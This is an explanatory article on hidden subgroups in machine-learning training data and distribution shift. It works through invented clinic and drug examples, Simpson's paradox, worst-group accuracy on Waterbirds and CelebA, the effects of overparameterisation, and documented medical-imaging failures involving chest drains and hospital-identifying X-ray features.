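# Hidden groups in training data and prediction under distribution shift

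## What are hidden groups, and what counts as a distribution shift?

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes information about a case, such as a patient's measurements, and returns a guess about something unknown, such as the diagnosis. Developers usually have a computer fit this function to past cases whose answers they already know. These cases usually span several hospitals, patient types or years, and the records often omit which case belongs to which. A hidden group is a part of the data that has its own statistical pattern and whose membership nobody recorded.

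Hidden groups matter because their shares of the population can change. A predictor fitted in one city can be less accurate in another where the proportions of each kind of patient differ, even if patients of each kind are the same in both cities. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the distribution of the data the predictor is used on. The term covers several situations, and a correction that works in one can make predictions worse in another.

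### Ordinary training

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Take a fictional clinic that wants to predict kidney disease (Y) from blood pressure (X), and keep both simple: pressure is high or normal, and a patient is ill or healthy. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of each of the four combinations. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The bar means "given". P(Y|X) is the risk of disease at a given blood pressure, which the clinic wants to know. P(X|Y) is the distribution of blood pressure among the ill and among the healthy.

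Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the function f with the smallest average loss on the n training cases. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the guess gets worse, and the quantity to minimise, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) write it in *Just Train Twice*, comes to

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every case counts equally, so a group that supplies 2% of the cases carries 2% of the weight. The procedure works because a large sample resembles the distribution it came from, so a small average loss on the sample tends to go with a small average loss on new cases from that distribution. This argument doesn't cover new cases from a different distribution. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) includes the same-distribution condition in its definition of the standard goal.

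With plenty of data, a flexible function and a suitable loss, ordinary training produces a model close to the training data's P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for noisy labels and unobserved influences on the outcome, whereas older theory often assumed that each input determines its label. For example, two patients with the same blood pressure can have different outcomes, and part of the reason may be that they belong to different groups that the records omit.

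### A mixture whose shares change

Suppose the clinic draws its patients from two districts, north and south, and nobody wrote down who came from where. The home district is the hidden group Z, and the clinic's data are a mixture:

P(X,Y) = Σ_z P(z) P(X,Y|z)

The overall frequency of ill patients with high blood pressure is the average of their frequencies within each district, weighted by each district's share of all patients. Amos Storkey described this model in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, which Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues edited in 2009. He used the term mixture component shift for cases where the source of each data point is unknown, the pattern within each source stays the same, and the proportions of the sources differ between training and use. He suspected that the wider family it belongs to might be the most common form of shift.

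In an invented example, 20% of patients in the north have high blood pressure. Kidney disease affects 10% of those patients and 5% of the rest. In the south, where diabetes is more common, 60% have high blood pressure, and kidney disease affects 40% of those patients and 20% of the rest. A clinic's training records cover 800 northerners and 200 southerners. Among the northerners, 160 have high blood pressure, and 16 of those have kidney disease. Among the southerners, 120 have high blood pressure, and 48 of those have kidney disease. In total, 64 of the 280 patients with high blood pressure have kidney disease, a risk of 23%. A second clinic serves the same districts but has 200 northerners and 800 southerners. There, 196 of the 520 patients with high blood pressure have kidney disease, a risk of 38%. The risks within each district are the same at both clinics, but the overall risk differs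 because it is an average weighted by how many patients with high blood pressure come from each district.

The blend comes from a sum over districts, P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X,z) P(z|X). The risk within each district, P(Y|X,z), is the same at both clinics. What moves is P(z|X): the chance that a patient with high blood pressure is a southerner rises from 43% to 92%. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive the general rule. With p for training and q for use,

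q(Y|X) ∝ Σ_z p(Y|X,z) p(z|X) · q(z)/p(z)

Each district's contribution grows or shrinks with its share of patients, so here the south's is multiplied by 4 and the north's by ¼. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. With the numbers above, the rule gives the correct 38%. The clinic cannot use the rule, though, because its records contain none of the terms on the right-hand side.

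Storkey noted that sources cause no such confusion if they do not overlap in X. If every southerner had higher blood pressure than every northerner, a precise reading would reveal the patient's district, and P(Y|X) would be the same at both clinics. The problem arises when groups have similar inputs but different outcomes. In extreme cases, the relation between X and Y in the pooled data is the opposite of the relation within every group, which is known as Simpson's paradox.

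### Types of shift

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers used different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. It proposed defining each kind of shift by which factor of P(X,Y) changes and which stays fixed. Covariate shift, in this strict sense, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Label shift, which the paper calls "prior probability shift", is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed. For example, if doctors lower the threshold at which a test result counts as kidney disease, the same patients with the same blood pressures receive more diagnoses. Concept shift also covers a change in P(X|Y) while P(Y) stays fixed, as when a clinic buys new pressure cuffs that read too high.

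In a subpopulation shift, the group proportions P(z) change while the distribution within each group, P(X,Y|z), stays fixed. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formalises this as two mixtures of the same groups with different weights. A group can have zero weight in the training data and still appear when the model is used. Hidden confounding shift is a change in the distribution of an unobserved variable that influences both X and Y. If that variable is group membership and the distribution within each group stays fixed, the result is a subpopulation shift with hidden groups.

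The effect of a change in Z on the observed data depends on which variables Z influences. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) presents the possibilities as causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from A to B means that A influences B. Kidney disease can illustrate all of them because high blood pressure damages the kidneys and damaged kidneys raise blood pressure.

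In the graph Z → X → Y, the group directly affects only the inputs. Suppose southerners eat more salt, which raises their blood pressure, and the districts differ in no other way. The risk is then 30% at high pressure and 5% at normal pressure in every district. A new mix of districts produces covariate shift.

In the graph Z → Y → X, the group directly affects only the outcome. Suppose the south's well water contains a toxin that damages kidneys, so that 30% of southerners are ill, compared with 5% of northerners. The disease raises blood pressure in the same way in both districts, so in each, 70% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have high blood pressure. Changing the mix of northerners and southerners produces label shift, because the overall illness rate changes while the rates of high blood pressure among the ill and the healthy stay the same.

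In the remaining graph, Z has arrows to both X and Y, as in the mixture above, where diabetes raises blood pressure and also harms the kidneys directly. A change in the mix of groups then produces hidden confounding shift. The table compares each version at the first clinic (80% northerners) and the second (20%).

| What differs in the south | High pressure, all patients | Ill, all patients | Ill, among those with high pressure | High pressure, among the ill |
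|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 28% → 52% | 12% → 18% | 30% → 30% | 70% → 87% |
| Well water | 25% → 33% | 10% → 25% | 28% → 54% | 70% → 70% |
| Diabetes | 28% → 52% | 11% → 27% | 23% → 38% | 57% → 73% |

With salt, a predictor that gives the correct risks at the first clinic also gives the correct risks at the second. With well water, the risks change, but the clinic can correct the predicted risks if it learns the new prevalence of the disease, because the distribution of blood pressure among the ill and among the healthy is unchanged. With diabetes, every column changes. P(X,Y|Z) stays fixed, but as Reddy and colleagues point out, this doesn't show up in the observed data because Z is not observed.

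A clinic that assumes the wrong type of shift gets the wrong risk estimate. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that when a hidden group influences everything, the standard adjustments for covariate shift and label shift both leave an error that more data cannot remove. In the diabetes version, the correct risk is 38%. A clinic that assumes covariate shift keeps its old estimate of 23%, and one that assumes label shift arrives at 46%, even if it knows the new prevalence exactly. In the salt version, the label shift adjustment changes a correct estimate of 30% to 41%.

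Researchers disagree about how often such mixed shifts occur. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change because they considered them rarer than the pure types and, at the time, impossible to solve. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) says that in medicine, shifts in several factors at once are more common than not. The limited direct evidence leans toward this second view. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compared skin cases from the United States and Colombia and found differences in the patients' ages, in the frequency of some conditions and in the images themselves. A handful of case studies cannot establish a rate, but the pure types seem to be convenient assumptions more than accurate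 descriptions of how hospital data differ.

These names also don't specify what caused the shift. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there look different, so staff try the usual remedy for covariate shift, which is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. This barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, and the proper fix is to calibrate the measurements.

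Authors use "covariate shift" in both a strict sense, where P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays fixed, and a looser one. Storkey and Sugiyama, in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, apply it to any difference between training and test distributions. Reddy and colleagues define it in a summary table only as a change in P(X), and add the condition that P(Y|X) is fixed when they discuss the graphs. Schrouff and colleagues write "exclusive covariate shift" when they mean that P(X) alone changes. One definition that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected even requires P(Y|X) to change.

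The loose usage of "covariate shift" can mislead. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that label shift normally changes P(X) too, so the two notions overlap unless an author adds an assumption to separate them. In the well-water row, for example, high blood pressure becomes more common, which is covariate shift in the loose sense, but the risk among those who have it also nearly doubles. This section uses the term in its strict sense from here on. Even in the strict sense, the training data define no P(Y|X) for inputs that never occur in them, so nobody can check whether it has stayed fixed for those inputs.

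### Average and worst-group accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases a predictor gets right. Suppose the first clinic adds blood tests to its inputs, builds a better predictor, and then finds out where each patient lived.

| District | Patients | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| South | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 904 | 90.4% |

The predictor's average accuracy is 90.4%, but it is wrong about 40% of southerners. At the second clinic, where the proportions are reversed, its average accuracy drops to 67.6%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the predictor does worst, which here is 60%.

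The worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on average accuracy. Average accuracy is a mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share, and a weighted mean cannot fall below its smallest member. The expected average therefore stays at or above 60% for any mix of northerners and southerners. Sagawa and colleagues use the same reasoning for losses, where the worst mixture of groups is always the one that consists entirely of the worst group. The bound holds only if the pattern inside each group stays the same and the list of groups is the right one. If the southerners were split by age, for example, accuracy for some age groups may well be below 60%.

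### Waterbirds and CelebA

Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing the groups. Researchers who study hidden groups therefore often use data whose groups they know, but withhold that information from the training procedure. Two image datasets are common in this work. In both, each group combines a label with a spurious feature, which is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere.

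Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean and lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). A predictor that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but it would misclassify every bird on a mismatched background. In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on each background, so the same predictor would do no better than chance.

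CelebA, which was not made for this purpose, consists of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, according to *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022). The usual task is to predict whether the hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. About 15% of the faces are blond, and only about 6% of those are male. The training set has 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, and 71,629 women and 66,874 men with other hair colours. A predictor that called every man "not blond" would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy on this set. The test set keeps this imbalance and includes just 180 blond men, so a single prediction changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

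Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on each dataset in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The Waterbirds average weights the four groups by their shares of the training data, because the test set is balanced. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, so for one of the four groups the network did worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

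## How do hidden groups bias a predictor with many inputs?

The networks in those tests fitted their training data well but still predicted poorly for some groups. Part of the reason also applies to linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. In linear regression, the bias has an exact formula.

### The formula for an omitted group

Suppose the outcome follows

Y = bX + a(Z) + noise

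X is a list of inputs and b holds their true slopes, which are the same in every group. The term a(Z) is a constant that depends on the group, and the noise is unrelated to both X and Z. Nobody recorded Z, so an analyst regresses Y on X alone by least squares, the version of ordinary training that minimises the average squared error. With plenty of data, the fitted coefficients are

Var(X)⁻¹ Cov(X,Y)

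Var(X) is the matrix of the inputs' variances and covariances, and Cov(X,Y) lists each input's covariance with the outcome. Putting the formula for Y into Cov(X,Y) gives Var(X)b + Cov(X,a(Z)), since the noise contributes nothing. Multiplying by Var(X)⁻¹ then gives

fitted coefficients = b + Var(X)⁻¹ Cov(X,a(Z))

The second term is the bias, which equals the coefficients from regressing a(Z) on X. The fitted model therefore uses the inputs partly as proxies for the group. The bias disappears if a(Z) is the same in every group or is uncorrelated with every input. Collecting more data from the same mix does not reduce the bias, because the formula does not depend on sample size.

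### Simpson's paradox

In an invented example, a hospital gives a drug to equal numbers of mild and severe patients, but its records don't show which patients were severe. X is the dose minus the standard dose. It averages 0 among mild patients and 4 among severe ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. The recovery score Y equals X for mild patients and X − 8 for severe ones, so an extra unit of the drug raises the score by one point in both groups.

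In the pooled data, the variance of X is 5, of which 1 comes from differences within the groups and 4 from the gap between their averages. The group term a(Z) is 0 for mild patients and −8 for severe ones, and its covariance with X is −8. The fitted slope is therefore 1 − 8/5 = −0.6. Higher doses go with better recovery within each group but worse recovery in the pooled data. This is Simpson's paradox, which Edward H. Simpson described in 1951.

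The fitted line is −0.8 − 0.6X. Its average squared error among mild patients is 3.2, whereas predicting the mild group's average score for each of them would give an error of 1. The line is still the best straight line for the pooled data, where its error is 3.2, compared with 5 for predicting the overall average for everyone.

The slope also depends on the share of severe patients. It would be +0.73 if 1% of the patients were severe and zero if about 7% were. Two hospitals that treat the same kinds of patients in different proportions can thus find opposite relations between dose and recovery.

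With several inputs, the bias can spread to an input unrelated to the group. Suppose the records also include body weight, scaled to a variance of 1. Weight has no effect on recovery and has the same average in both groups, but heavier patients get somewhat larger doses (a covariance of 0.5 within each group). The regression then gives weight a coefficient of +0.84 instead of 0. Of two patients on the same high dose, the heavier one is more likely to be a mild case who got that dose because of their weight, so weight helps predict recovery in this mix of groups.

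### Inputs that reveal the group

Suppose the hospital also measures a blood marker, W = Z + noise, where Z is 0 for mild patients and 1 for severe ones. The formula gives these results when the regression uses both dose and marker.

| Noise variance of the marker | Coefficient on dose | Coefficient on marker | Squared error in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | −0.60 | – | 3.20 |
| 0.25 | −0.33 | −1.33 | 2.67 |
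| 0.01 | +0.73 | −6.67 | 0.53 |
| 0 | +1.00 | −8.00 | 0.00 |

The marker has no effect on recovery, but the regression gives it weight because it carries information about a(Z). The more information it carries, the less the regression relies on dose to estimate a(Z). The marker must be very accurate to correct the slope on dose. With normally distributed noise, a marker that sorts 95% of patients correctly with a simple cut-off still leaves that slope slightly negative.

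Such an input helps when the mix of groups changes but the marker's relation to the group and the pattern within each group stay the same. The error is then 0.53 in both groups, and therefore in any mix of them. Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the average of a hidden variable differed between environments. A regression on X alone gave a slope with the wrong sign. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, corrected the sign, and adding an input that carried information about the hidden variable further improved predictions in new environments. They offer this as an explanation for a result by Nastl and Hardt. Across 16 real tabular datasets, predictors that used every available input did better on both familiar and shifted data than predictors restricted to likely causes of the outcome.

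The same input does harm when its relation to the group changes, and an input that was very reliable in training can do the most harm. Suppose a second hospital does not measure the marker, and its staff fill in the training average of 0.5 for everyone. The model trained with the accurate marker (noise variance 0.01) has a squared error of 12.1, nearly four times that of the model without a marker. The model trained with the noisier marker (0.25) has an error of 3.6, because it gave the marker less weight.

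Relying on the background in Waterbirds is harmful for a related reason. The match between bird and background disappears in the test set, whereas severity lowers the recovery score at every hospital. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, which implies that such reliance can improve predictions when new data come from the training distribution. An analyst who looks only at average error on such data therefore has no reason to remove the feature.

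### One classification rule for several groups

A straight line is a poor choice for the drug example because the dose is a strong indicator of severity. A flexible curve could follow Y = X at low doses and Y = X − 8 at high ones, which would lower the average squared error from 3.2 to about 1.1. The best prediction from the dose is X − 8·P(severe|X), where P(severe|X) still depends on the mix of groups in the training data.

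The same holds for classification, because P(Y|X) is an average of the groups' risks, as it was at the two clinics. Suppose that among patients with a certain scan result, 90% of group A and 20% of group B are ill. The overall risk is 0.2 + 0.7·P(A|X), which exceeds one half when group A makes up more than about 43% of these patients. Below that share, the most accurate single answer is "healthy", which is wrong for 90% of group A and 20% of group B. Above it, the most accurate answer is "ill", which is wrong for 10% of group A and 80% of group B.

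Each answer is the best for its own mix of groups, but neither works well for both groups. A larger model or more scans of the same kind would not help, because the scan does not show which group a patient belongs to. Doing better than either answer requires information about the patient's group, which some methods try to recover from proxies (other observed variables that are noisily related to the group).

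In other data, a single rule could work for every group. For example, a bird's shape identifies it on any background. If a predictor fails a group in such data, it is because training produced a different rule from among those available.

### Rare groups and difficult groups

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, separate two causes of hidden stratification, which is uneven performance across unlabelled subclasses within a labelled class. The first is inherent hardness, defined as the lowest worst-group error that any function of the permitted kind can reach. Only a richer kind of function or new inputs that separate the classes better can reduce it. The second cause is imbalance. A rare group adds little to the average loss, so ordinary training can neglect it even when a better function is available. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (2020), a plain-language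 account of the same work, illustrates both causes with cats and dogs, where some breeds of cat look like dogs and others hardly appear in the data.

Sohoni and colleagues construct an example with two inputs and four groups to show that imbalance can be sufficient on its own. Each group is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation α. The two rare groups together make up a share α of the data, so they become rarer and more compact as α shrinks. The classifier is a logistic regression, whose boundary between the positive and negative classes is a straight line. The table gives each group's centre and its distance from two such lines, which is negative if the centre is on the wrong side.

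| Group | Share of data | Centre | Distance, ordinary training | Distance, best line for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, common | (1 − α)/2 | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Positive, rare | α/2 | (−4, 2) | −1.4 | 2.9 |
| Negative, common | (1 − α)/2 | (−4, −4) | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Negative, rare | α/2 | (4, −2) | −1.4 | 2.9 |

As α approaches zero, the common groups account for almost all of the average loss. Ordinary training then produces the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which is as far as possible from the common groups' centres but puts both rare groups on the wrong side. Its accuracy on the rare groups falls towards zero at least as fast as α. The line x₂ = x₁/4 is equally far from all four centres, and its accuracy on every group approaches 100%, so the task is not inherently hard. An analyst who knew the groups could find this line by minimising the loss of the worst one, and the paper's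 method, GEORGE, is designed to do the same with groups estimated by clustering.

The proof assumes a limit on the length of the weight vector, a common form of regularisation (a restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely). The limit determines how rare a group must be before the line misclassifies it. With weights of length ½, the line runs through the centres of the rare groups when these make up about 5% of the data. That share falls to about 0.4% at length 1 and about 0.002% at length 2. Longer weights make the model more confident, so common examples that it already classifies correctly add almost nothing to the loss, and the few misclassified ones dominate. With no limit, the line would end up separating all four groups.

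A group with poor results will not necessarily benefit from more training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this on images and text in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They took models already trained on part of a dataset and trained them further on versions of the data that were equal in size but varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On a set of chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the further training included only such patients or none. On a set of skin images from several sources, accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower when the model had seen no images from it. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training, nor the model's initial performance on it, nor label imbalance consistently predicted which groups would benefit.

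The benefit did correlate with how far apart the groups lay in the model's internal features. Alloula and colleagues also prove part of this link. If two groups with the same label have nearly the same distribution of features, retraining only the model's last layer on a different mix cannot change the accuracy on either group much relative to the other. The Gaussian example fits this pattern, since the common and the rare positive group are more than eight units apart. The evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is preliminary, but the experiments do show that low accuracy on a small group is not enough evidence that its size is the cause.

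### Large networks

In the Gaussian example the classifier has only two inputs, so it can fit the rare examples only by moving the line to a place that also suits new examples from those groups. A large network can be overparameterised, meaning it has enough adjustable parameters to fit every training example, including the rare ones, by using details peculiar to each image.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, giving each group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. As the networks grew, the training error went to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though the average test error fell. The largest errors were on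 blond men, the smallest group. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, and no model that fitted the training data perfectly got below 42.4%.

Their explanation is that training tends towards solutions that memorise few examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, where that feature points to the wrong label. A model that uses the relevant feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is too noisy to predict the label, and these occur in all groups. Using the spurious feature therefore requires less memorising if the majority is large and the spurious feature is less noisy than the relevant one.

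One experiment compared models of different sizes on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in majority groups, with a relevant feature much noisier than the spurious one. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were the same size, or when noise replaced the spurious feature, large models also had the lowest worst-group error.

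The paper proves the explanation for a linear model with many added noise inputs. Logistic regression tends towards the shortest weight vector that fits the training data. The squared length needed to fit the data grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the number of all examples if it uses the relevant feature. When minority examples are rare enough (at most one in 2,001 in the theorem) and the spurious feature has little enough noise, the shortest weight vector misclassifies at least two thirds of new examples from the worst group.

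The proof also explains why giving the minority more weight had so little effect. Once a linear model can fit every example, training leads to the same solution with or without the weights. Deleting majority examples changes the solution because it reduces the number of examples that a model using the relevant feature must memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than any network trained on all the data with weights. Some other weighting schemes do affect overparameterised models. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) studies adjustments based on group size, which lower the error on the worst group but raise it on the majority.

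Later work confirms that a network can fit a rare group perfectly and learn almost nothing about it that generalizes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on 800 images per dataset, with only 8 images in each minority group. One task was to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, which differed in colour. The researchers selected the images so that 98% of those with cancer came from one hospital and 98% of those without came from the other. The network reached 100% training accuracy in all four groups and 99% accuracy on validation data with the same mix. On a balanced test set, its average accuracy was 55.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. In an artificial task, where the brightness of a small square determined the label and the brightness of the background nearly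 always matched it, worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. These conditions were deliberately extreme. Validation accuracy did not reveal the problem because the validation data had the same mix of groups as the training data.

Fitting every example also removes a possible warning sign. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) points out that training loss ends near zero for both majority and minority examples. In its experiments on Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, close to the 60.0% reported in 2019.

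A network that fails on a rare group may still have learned the features it needs. The last layer of an image classifier is usually a linear model whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers, so it can give too much weight to features that reveal the group, much as the regression did with the blood marker. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that retraining only this layer, on separate data with a better balance of groups, greatly improves worst-group accuracy. That would be impossible if the earlier layers had discarded the relevant information. In Delzer and Bender's study, retraining the last layer on eight images per group raised worst-group accuracy in the task with the squares only from 1.8% to 4.8%. They had to reuse images that the network already fitted perfectly, which probably weakened the method.

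On CelebA and Waterbirds, smaller networks were safer for rare groups only under the weighted training that Sagawa and colleagues used. Under ordinary training, they found poor worst-group results at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training more widely, with several kinds of image and language network. Larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group. Networks that started from random weights did not improve with size. Networks first trained on another large dataset did improve with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. On two CelebA tasks, size made little difference even with this pre-training.

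Better results for the worst group do not necessarily narrow its gap with the average. *AGRO* (2022) found that larger models and better pre-training raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but did not change the gap between them. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared four sizes of one image network on seven datasets. Overall performance rose slightly with size, but performance on the worst-off group did not consistently improve.

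In the largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, without further training. They measured how closely the models' ranking by size agreed with their ranking by accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.68 for accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and 0.48 for worst-group accuracy on CelebA. It was only 0.05 on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type of car. When two models differed only in size, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars, although the UrbanCars results varied widely and rose almost as often as they fell.

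The amount of training data was a better guide than model size, with an agreement of 0.41 on UrbanCars. How the data is selected also seems to matter. Among models trained on roughly two billion image-text pairs, those using a carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those using an unfiltered one. The two sets of models also differ in design, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

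## Where have hidden groups caused failures in practice?

In benchmarks such as Waterbirds, researchers know the groups in advance, but in other datasets someone first has to notice that a group exists. Many of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where a doctor can re-examine the images.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of finding hidden subclasses. In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses beforehand and labels the test data with them, so this method can only find subclasses the expert thought of. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, but a rare subclass may produce too few mistakes to stand out. In algorithmic measurement, a program searches for subclasses,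 usually by clustering cases with similar features, and an expert then examines the clusters with high error rates. This fails if those features don't separate the subclass from the other cases.

The study's main finding came from an error audit, in which a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs the network had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

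The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for collapsed lungs without one. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the detector did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

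In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so patients without one were in the minority. They were probably also harder to diagnose, because small untreated collapses are subtle and radiologists often miss them. The data collection also tied drains to the diagnosis, because the images came from ordinary care and many showed patients after treatment. The study does not separate these three effects. In a dataset of skin lesions, coloured patches are linked to the diagnosis in a similar way.

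Schema completion on two other datasets showed that rarity alone is a poor guide to which groups a model will do badly on. A hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. It found 95.7% of the rarest type, which had 29 cases, and this was not significantly below the overall rate. A network that sorted bone X-rays into normal and abnormal had an AUC of 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases. Its AUC was only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% and was the most common of the three abnormalities examined. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

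Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also varied rarity and label quality directly, using everyday photographs. Removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training data cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only 4 points. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain images cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%.

Their test of algorithmic measurement had mixed results. In the chest X-rays, a simple clustering method produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images showed drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. In the bone X-rays, the method did not separate the subclasses the radiologist had identified.

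A hidden group can also explain a performance gap between recorded groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Researchers first rebalanced the data by sex and altered the parts of the images that differ between men and women, but neither step closed the gap. Olesen and colleagues (2024) later found that men and women had different proportions of chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease. Once the test data was balanced for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

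### Models that recognise the hospital

The hospital can act as a hidden group even if it is not among the model's inputs, because the images may reveal it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but most other regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

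A pneumonia detector trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two systems combined. Within each system, its AUC was much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined AUC was higher because it included comparisons between patients at different hospitals, where knowing the hospital is often enough to rank the two patients correctly. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

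The detector's AUC at Indiana was 0.815, well below the combined figure of 0.931 but no worse than its results within either of the hospitals it was trained on. The drop therefore comes more from the inflated combined figure than from any particular difficulty with Indiana's patients.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the inflation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They varied the rate at each hospital but kept the overall rate at 5%.

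| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals combined | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the detector did on the combined test. The results at Indiana suggest that it also did worse elsewhere, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores there, 0.641 and 0.732, overlap.

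The problem was the link between hospital and diagnosis, though neither hospital was rare in the data. This link came partly from how each hospital collected its data. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

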